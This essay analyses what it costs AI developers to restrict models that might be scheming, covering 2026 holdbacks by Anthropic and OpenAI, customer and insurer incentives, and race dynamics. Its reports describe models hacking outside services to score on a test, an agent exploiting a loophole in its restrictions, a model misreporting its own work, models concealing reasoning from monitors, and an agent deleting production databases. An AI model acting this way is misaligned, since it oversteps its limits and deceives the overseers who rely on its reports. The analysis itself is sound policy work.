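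Players with similar averages can play very differently. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. 95% of GPT-5-nano's games followed just three of them. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but more than half of its games fitted none of the eleven.

The language models also reacted to different things. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move. It predicted Claude Sonnet 5's next move just as well but barely predicted GPT-5-nano's. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People chose almost the same way at 60% as at 90%.

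Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last. This resembles the catch-up effect in people, but it reversed when the prompt told the model to be more willing to take risks. The number of players had no consistent effect. Any effect would be hard to interpret, because the players share 4 points a round however many there are. With five players, each loses 0.2 points a round if all choose Safe.

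Small changes to the prompt mattered more than the race itself. Changing the player's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran their full comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but anyone using language models to predict how AI companies will behave could still get almost any answer by changing the prompt.

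### If the restricted model was aligned

Slowing down helps in Gan's model because the danger is real and safety knowledge grows during the delay. If the restricted model is in fact aligned, the only benefit to the developer is having been protected in case it was scheming.

The payoffs in Gan's model show how much this changes the cost. In the next table, the middle column uses the 75% danger of the main scenario. The last column assumes there was never any danger but keeps the rivals at the speeds they chose in the main scenario.

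| Restrained developer's research share | Loss in expected payoff if the danger is real | Loss if there was no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 23% |
| 5% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.06% | 21% | 54% |

If the danger is real, a developer can cut its research by four-fifths and lose almost none of its expected payoff, because its better chance of survival makes up for its worse chance of winning the prize. If there is no danger, the same cut reduces its payoff by nearly a quarter. A developer that sees a 25% chance of danger would expect to lose 21%, close to the loss with no danger, because most of its expected payoff comes from the cases in which nothing would have gone wrong.

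One developer's restraint also protects rivals that do not restrain themselves. In the dangerous case, a developer that cuts its research to 10% raises each rival's expected payoff by about 40%, because the rivals are safer and more likely to win.

These figures apply best when a developer delegates research to AI more slowly. The model leaves out lost sales, which are the main cost of requiring approval for customers' agents or limiting a release.

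Restricting an aligned model could still reduce later dangers if it gave researchers more time to learn how to make the next one safe. In Gan's model, this knowledge grows steadily with time, whether or not AI helps. In practice, a restriction may also keep the developer's best model out of safety research, so researchers would learn less from each month of delay. If they learned nothing, a slower race would only prolong exposure to the danger, and in Gan's model even a common rule would then not slow the race.

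## What happened when developers held models back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models in 2026 while rivals carried on. Some of these limits guarded against a model that might be misaligned, so they count as restrictions in the sense used here. Others guarded against misuse or theft, and a company would want those limits even if it were certain the model was aligned.

| What the developer held back | When | Main concern |
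|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | Misuse |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks in July and August | Models breaking out of tests |
| OpenAI: research on Astra | From 7 August | Hacking, by people or by the model itself |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September | The model's own conduct |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Theft and possible misalignment |
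| Anthropic: new models in capability research | 14 days after training each one | AI research outrunning human checks |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Misuse |

### Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April but gave access only to selected organisations. It called the model too dangerous for the public, mainly because people could have used it to break into computer systems. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of the company, quotes an October post on X by Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

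Amodei gave no exact figure. If the lead was six months, a four-month hold used up two-thirds of the time in which Anthropic could have sold the best model on the market. He was defending the company's record, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large.

Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos, but this probably did not slow its research much. Its research teams were already using a preview version in March, so the delay did not compound as it would have under a ban on internal use. The safety benefit was incomplete because an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

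### OpenAI's summer

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). They did this without being told to, because they were trying to score well on a cybersecurity test.

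On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI continued working on products for customers.

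On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026), a model with this ability can find and exploit severe unknown security holes, or attack well-defended targets, without human help. Such a model is dangerous if a criminal uses it or if it acts on its own. OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments and stopped any work on it that did not yet meet the new standard.

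According to figures OpenAI published in September, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. Astra-class work therefore used about a quarter of these processors before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%.

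The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the computing power was moved to other work rather than left idle. A company with plenty of other research to do loses less from restricting one model than a company that depends entirely on that model. But OpenAI's researchers presumably preferred the Astra work, so the replacement work was worth less to them, though the figures don't show how much less.

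The figures also start from an unusually low baseline. OpenAI had already cut its reinforcement learning sharply after 20 July, and most of the computing power it gave Astra between then and 6 August went to testing the new safeguards. The 59.2% therefore excludes whatever Astra research had already lost by 6 August.

Moving the chips may have reduced the safety benefit of holding a model back as well as the competitive disadvantage. If researchers use the chips to train other models that are nearly as capable, the company keeps learning how to build the next dangerous model.

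In August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. It said its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike the pause, this extra computing continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after announcing restrictions on it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had warned that the restrictions could delay any release. OpenAI reserved the most sensitive capabilities for approved users and charged 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra*, written about nine hours after the launch, rated the launch more successful than those of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Since OpenAI had not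 published a release date before the restrictions, outsiders cannot work out how many weeks of sales it lost.

OpenAI and Anthropic handled similar dangers differently. Altman wrote in August that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy, and OpenAI sold Astra widely with some capabilities locked. Anthropic withheld all of Mythos from the public for months. If the locks work, OpenAI's approach gives up far fewer sales for the same protection against misuse. Neither approach protects much against a scheming model, because approved users and the company's own staff still run it with its full abilities.

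### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding a model back because of the model's own behavior. The company had planned to offer it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex as early as October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The new model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to stop work early.

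Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model OpenAI cancelled had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on with tasks without checking with them, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky.

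These faults are evidence of misalignment but not of scheming, since a careful schemer would probably have passed the tests. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore not an example of OpenAI restricting a model that might have been aligned.

OpenAI hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so its work was not all lost, and its GPT-6.2 models were on sale by late November. But it went one to two months longer than planned without a successor to GPT-6 Astra on the market. During that time it may have given up first place to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have beaten Opus 5.5, or how many customers would have put up with a model that misreported its own work.

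Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that shortly before this, OpenAI had also stopped training its strongest models on tasks that involve external tools. An agent had found a loophole in its internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI described the two decisions as separate.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision. If Anthropic is not satisfied by January, it will extend the delay.

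Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though safety work is exempt. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads.

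Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a footnote, he added that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

The 14-day wait slows research less. If a new model makes research 1.8 times as fast as the one before, as in METR's pilot, each wait loses about six days of progress. If bottlenecks reduce the loss to 10% of the wait, as in the earlier coding example, it is about a day and a half. The staff moves could slow research more, because they don't end after two weeks and they take away people who led capability research. Anthropic has not published what share of its capability staff is moving, so the effect is hard to estimate.

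The pretraining delay could not have affected Anthropic's sales by early December, because the model would not have been finished by then even if pretraining had begun in November as planned. Any lost sales will come later in 2027, when Anthropic would otherwise have had a newer model to sell.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

In February 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately.

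This limit restricted how a customer could use the model, and the objection to mass surveillance would have remained even if the model had been perfectly aligned. The immediate penalty was political. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, which is small compared with its revenue of several billion dollars a quarter, but the label could also discourage defence contractors from using Claude. Because customers did not impose the penalty, the episode provides little evidence of what they would pay for a less restricted model. It does show how quickly a rival can take over work that a more cautious company turns down.

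### Whether the cautious companies fell behind

Anthropic grew fastest while it was holding Mythos back. The growth rates and half-year revenue in its prospectus imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second (up 145%) and $16.8 billion in the third (up 45%). At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion. The equivalent figure in July 2025 was nearly $4.5 billion, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

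Revenue growth during the hold doesn't show that the hold was cheap, because Anthropic had other models to sell. The cost is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned if everyone could have bought Mythos. If general sales of Mythos would have added a tenth to second-quarter revenue, the hold cost almost $1.2 billion in that quarter alone, and revenue grew by 145% instead of 170%. Growth also slowed after the hold ended, but that doesn't show that releasing Mythos hurt sales.

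A company that delays a release can lose a market opening and still catch up technically. Anthropic finished its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for safety testing, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But by March 2024, Anthropic was selling a model that was, by some measures, the most capable available to the public.

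Rivals did not slow down when either company did. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* quotes Altman as writing that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. While OpenAI was restricting Astra, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the previous version's original price.

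Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's pretraining delay didn't give Google that rank, because a model Anthropic began training in November would not have been ready in time.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both still among the leaders in early December, but they were already ahead of most other developers before they held any models back. A company with a lead can be more cautious and still stay ahead, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. If the strongest companies are also the most willing to wait, caution and commercial success will go together even when every delay costs money. A fair test would compare two similar companies, only one of which held its model back, and there was no such pair in 2026.

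### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At first sight, investors seem to have thought a six-week delay would be harmless or even beneficial.

But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. Tech Trenches notes this and says it cannot tell how much of the rise came from the announcement. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and 11% by early afternoon, so a good part of the gain came later in the day.

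Investors also already knew about the delay. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new model by more than a month, and it mentioned the decision again to journalists on 24 November. The new information on 30 November included Amodei's call for legal limits on every leading developer, which might reassure investors who feared that Anthropic would slow down alone.

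The shares were already volatile. Anthropic sold them at $83 on 19 November, and they fell to $73.85 on 25 November. Within a few days they had risen 24% to $91.88, their last close before the announcement. We can't tell from one day's movement what investors think six weeks are worth when the price swings that much.

### Doubts about the delays

Tech Trenches also doubts that outsiders could ever confirm the pretraining delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The author still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same doubt applies to the 14-day wait. Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research, and it has not announced that anyone will log or check which projects use the new model.

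The author also complains that holding back barely affected Anthropic's sales. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading. Apart from some delayed launches, all Anthropic held back in the autumn was a training run that customers could not see. The author suspects that warnings about danger help sell the company, since they keep coming close to product launches and fundraising, but concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

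Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

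The autumn delays left current products mostly unaffected, as the sceptics say, but a company that delays pretraining loses future sales. Its continued sales of existing models are therefore weak evidence about the cost. The lack of outside checks is harder to answer. Amodei writes that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Such an evaluator could check when a training run was planned to start, when it actually started, and which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. It could publish the answers without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. METR's study of Anthropic ended on 29 October, before the pretraining would have begun.

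A delay can be worthwhile even if the developer loses little by it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that developers should be judged by whether they take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not by a fixed number of weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view and adds that market pressure will help decide how long such efforts last. By Toner's standard, OpenAI's two-week pause succeeded if the new safeguards worked. But if the company lost little by pausing, the pause is weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss.

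### Models that may never go on sale

In late November the question became whether some models should be released at all. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies doubted their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

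Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main worries, that reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to game its rewards and get round its safeguards, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them. Outsiders cannot examine the tests behind these anonymous accounts, but the accounts fit the conduct that OpenAI reported in GPT-6.1 Astra and UK AISI's finding that recent models are harder to monitor.

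Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". In OpenAI's July incident, the models were in internal testing when they broke into other companies' systems, which supports the spokesperson's first point.

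A developer that uses a model only internally can lose billions of dollars in sales, though the model still helps with its research. If the model is aligned, customers go without a useful product while the company keeps extending its technical lead. If the model is scheming, much of the danger remains, because it may still be working on the company's code, security and next model, where it could do some of the worst damage.

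The companies could also sell some of what such a model can do without offering the model itself. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that one option under consideration is to provide access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Unreleased models can clearly do work worth selling. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This approach would recover part of the lost revenue, but the model would still be running inside the company, and some researchers warn that internal testing and use are risky too.

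## When caution brings a commercial gain

A restriction can also earn a developer money. Customers may prefer a careful supplier, researchers may prefer a careful employer, and a company that prevents an accident doesn't have to pay for it. If these gains are worth *g*, the restriction's net cost is *c* − *g*, and a developer that looks only to its own interests should restrict when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* − *g*.

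In the earlier invented example, a restriction cost 2 units and the developer would bear 10 units of the harm from a scheming model, so it restricted only if the probability of scheming was above 20%. If restricting also brought in 1 unit of extra business, the threshold would fall to 10%. With 2 units, the extra business would cover the cost of the restriction even if the model was certainly aligned. Greater liability would also lower the threshold, by raising *s*. If courts made the developer pay for a fifth of the harm instead of a tenth, the threshold would fall from 20% to 10% without any extra business.

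### What customers pay for

Most of the evidence about business customers comes from surveys by investors in AI companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report a survey of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI. Executives who used Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis consistently cited rapid gains in capability as the reason. Trust mattered more in the choice of applications, where 65% preferred established suppliers when possible because of trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with existing systems. That preference helps Microsoft more than an AI developer that holds models back.

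An older survey looks more favourable to safety. When Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked organisations in 2024 why they switched models, 46% named security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance (quoted in Willison, 2024). But "security and safety" could refer to anything from data leaks to offensive answers, so we can't tell whether any of these customers wanted protection from a misaligned model.

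The two investors also disagree about which company leads the market. VentureBeat, relying on Menlo's figures from December 2025, gives Anthropic 40% of business spending on language models and OpenAI 27%, and argues that customers choose Claude because it is more predictable. Its evidence for this explanation includes one executive's post on X. A month later, Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Each firm's survey puts the company it invested in first. The samples also differ. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups, while an earlier Menlo survey of 150 technical decision-makers, described by TechBriefly (2025), included start-ups. Predictability may well attract customers, but these surveys don't separate its effect from that of capability.

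Consumers responded when Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms in February 2026. According to Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to first on 28 February. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% the day after OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. The analytics company Similarweb cautioned in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) that some of Claude's rise may have come from growing interest in AI tools generally.

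These customers were rewarding a refusal they could read about in the news. A rule that keeps a new model out of the company's own research for two weeks is unlikely to lead to many downloads.

### Whether careful employers attract better staff

Anthropic has been successful at hiring. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had also kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. SignalFire says some of the movement was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup".

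*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Faster growth raises this ratio even if the same share of staff leaves. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year, one that doubles in size hires 11 people for every leaver, while one that grows by 20% hires 3. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%.

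Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Researchers also missed the freedom to do open-ended science. Nolan does not list safety among the reasons. Anthropic has since gone public and can no longer offer recruits pre-IPO shares, so the next few years of hiring data may show more clearly how much its reputation for caution helps it recruit.

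A company with such a reputation can also lose staff who come to think it isn't careful enough. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and called on other employees to do the same.

### What incidents cost

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production databases and their backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The agent had broader access than it needed and broke its safety rules, and no attacker was involved. An approval step for deletions might have saved the data whether or not the model was scheming, and a customer who has lost a database can easily see the value of such a step.

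Investors punish failures like this. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, comparing each company's share price around the failure with what it would normally have been. Failures reduced the companies' value, small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Inaccurate output hurt share prices most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. The study could not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was listed.

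Another event study, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), found an average short-term loss of 21%, but it covered only five firms, so one firm losing all its value could account for nearly all of that average. Investors also seem to distinguish between kinds of AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* to measure how strongly companies' shares responded to news about several kinds of risk, and found that the effect on returns varied by kind.

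A company has less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to investors. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors about the first kind of harm but not the second.

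Across all the incidents, companies disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. Allmendinger and colleagues measured disclosure, not cost, so some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive. They think a more likely explanation is that companies leave out harms that nobody can hold them accountable for. If they are right, *s* is close to zero for much of the damage a scheming model could do to the public.

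### What insurers reward

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurance could make caution profitable. Companies adopt better safeguards to get lower premiums, the safeguards become standard and cheaper, and more customers are then willing to use the technology. This requires insurers that are willing to cover AI and can tell careful companies from careless ones.

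Many insurers, however, were moving to exclude AI from their policies in 2026. In January the body that drafts standard policy wording for most US commercial insurers published clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar exclusions will spread to most other kinds of policy. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. A scheming model could cause losses of this kind, because every copy would have the same goals.

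Insurance may give customers a reason to prefer less autonomous agents. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, insurers usually write cyber policies with intruders in mind. If a company's own agent deletes records using valid credentials, the policy may not pay, and a payout becomes less likely as the agent gets more autonomy. Policies that do cover AI may cap that coverage at a fraction of the total limit, such as $500,000 out of $5 million. A business that wants to stay insured might therefore accept an agent that asks for approval, so the developer would lose less by requiring approval.

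New insurance policies could weaken that incentive. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to cover small and medium-sized US businesses when their AI agents exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Unless Cowbell charges less to cover agents that rarely do this, its customers will have less reason to pay extra for a well-behaved agent.

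Developers would gain little from paying less for their own insurance. Semafor reports that OpenAI may have had as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the amount differ. If that cover cost 5% a year, or $15 million, a 20% discount for restricting its models would save a developer $3 million a year, which Anthropic earns in under half an hour at its third-quarter rate.

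A discount would be worth more on a larger policy, but larger policies may not be available. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. EconoFact says insurers lack reliable data for predicting AI losses, and they have even less data on scheming. Public cases of a developer paying a lower premium because it restricted its own model are hard to find.

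### Faults that customers can see

Customers can complain or leave when a model deletes files, invents facts or lies about its work, so a developer that fixes these faults soon benefits. If 10,000 companies use its agents and 1% of them suffer a serious error each year, an approval rule that halves the rate prevents about 50 errors in the first year.

Even then, developers have a reason to aim for what customers like, which may not be what an aligned model would do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people talked to chatbots without knowing which version they had, rated the conversations, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot next time. They preferred the standard version to a more sycophantic one. They may still have liked some flattery, and the paper suggests that companies may already have adjusted their models to the amount users prefer.

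A scheming model gives customers no reason to complain until it is too late, so when a developer restricts its model to guard against scheming, customers notice only the delays. It would also take a long time to tell from track records whether a careful developer is safer than a careless one. Suppose the careless developer has a 2% chance of disaster each year and the careful one has a 1% chance. The careless developer still has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, compared with 90% for the careful one. Most of the time, neither would have had a disaster, and the only difference customers would see is that the careful developer's product was slower.

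People will pay for a quality they can't see if someone can guarantee it. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label promising that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, and people who used the personalised AI service tended to bid above it. But the label removed all doubt about leaks, which the paper acknowledges many real labels could not do, and nobody can yet offer such a guarantee against scheming.

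A developer can promise that its agent will ask before deleting a file, and customers can check whether it does. They can also check many promises about privacy and advertising. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), for example, people chose between AI plans that differed in price, in whether staff read conversations or used them for training, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. A promise that a model isn't scheming is much harder to sell, because a careless developer can make the same promise and customers can't tell the careful developer from the careless one. At best, a developer can sell protection against scheming indirectly, through approval rules that customers accept to catch honest mistakes.

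A public disaster would make customers care about scheming, but a careful developer might not benefit much. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects rogue AI to affect investors partly through legal liability and tighter regulation. Liability may fall mainly on the company at fault, but new regulation would probably apply to its competitors too.

### The race to the top

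Amodei argues that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. In what he calls a "race to the top", other companies adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they feel pressure to match its responsible practices because those practices attract talented people. He explicitly distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's example comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice X, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He does not say how many candidates did this or which practices other companies adopted, so the only evidence for the recruitment example is his own account.

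AI companies have copied one another's safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards when its models reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that some companies also built filters like its own against biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with similar policies.

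A restriction costs the developer that introduced it less once rivals copy it. Suppose a restriction costs 2 units, 1.5 of them in sales lost to less careful rivals, but also attracts customers who like caution, who are worth 0.5 units. The net cost is 1.5 units, so with 10 units of harm at stake, the developer restricts if the probability of scheming is above 15%. If every rival adopts the restriction, the developer stops losing sales to them but no longer attracts customers by being more careful. Its net cost falls to 0.5 units and its threshold to 5%.

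Developers can copy a policy document more easily than a costly restriction. Anthropic says the safeguards it has introduced so far came at a reasonable cost, but that no company might be able to meet the higher safeguard levels alone. Its tests often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. A developer that suspects scheming but cannot prove it would have the same trouble persuading its rivals.

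Weaker standards can also spread from one company to another. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, says the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. An Anthropic employee replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI saw some merit in being honest about this, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

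Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy. The race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30%. If rivals copy the leader's safety practices and this cuts the chance by a fifth, it falls to 24%. If the faster race then raises it by a quarter, it returns to 30%.

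Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor exchange because Anthropic's standard, the "top" that others are supposed to copy, is still "woefully inadequate". Rivals then copy precautions that reduce the danger only a little, while Anthropic's lead pushes them to move faster. He likes the recruitment tactic but worries that candidates may praise X just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

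Mowshowitz also notes that a company can race to the top from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works, though less powerfully. The history of the scaling policy supports them. According to Menlo's figures, Anthropic had only 12% of the business market in 2023 and OpenAI had about half, yet OpenAI soon adopted a policy similar to Anthropic's. A company may therefore be able to spread a light precaution without leading the market, though it is much less certain that it could spread a burdensome one.

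### Spending part of a lead

A leader can also take some precautions and stay ahead without any help from customers or rivals. If it is *m* months ahead and a precaution takes *d* months, it will still be first as long as *d* is less than *m*. It loses some of the sales it would have made while ahead, but it cannot save those months for later, because its rivals will catch up unless it keeps improving.

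In practice, developers don't know *m*, since they can't see each other's unreleased models. Suppose a company thinks it is three months ahead, but its true lead is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five months. A precaution that takes six weeks leaves it in front in four of the five cases. One that takes three months leaves it in front in only two cases and level in one. A company that badly wants to stay first should therefore limit its precautions to much less time than its best estimate of its lead.

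Leads may also shrink as AI speeds up research. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that the gaps between breakthroughs are already getting shorter. If a rival two months behind doubles its pace, it needs only one month to reach the leader's present level. A safety review that takes people six weeks would get no faster, so it would fit within the old lead but not the new one. The leader would have to speed up its safety work, perhaps by giving more of it to the model it is unsure about.

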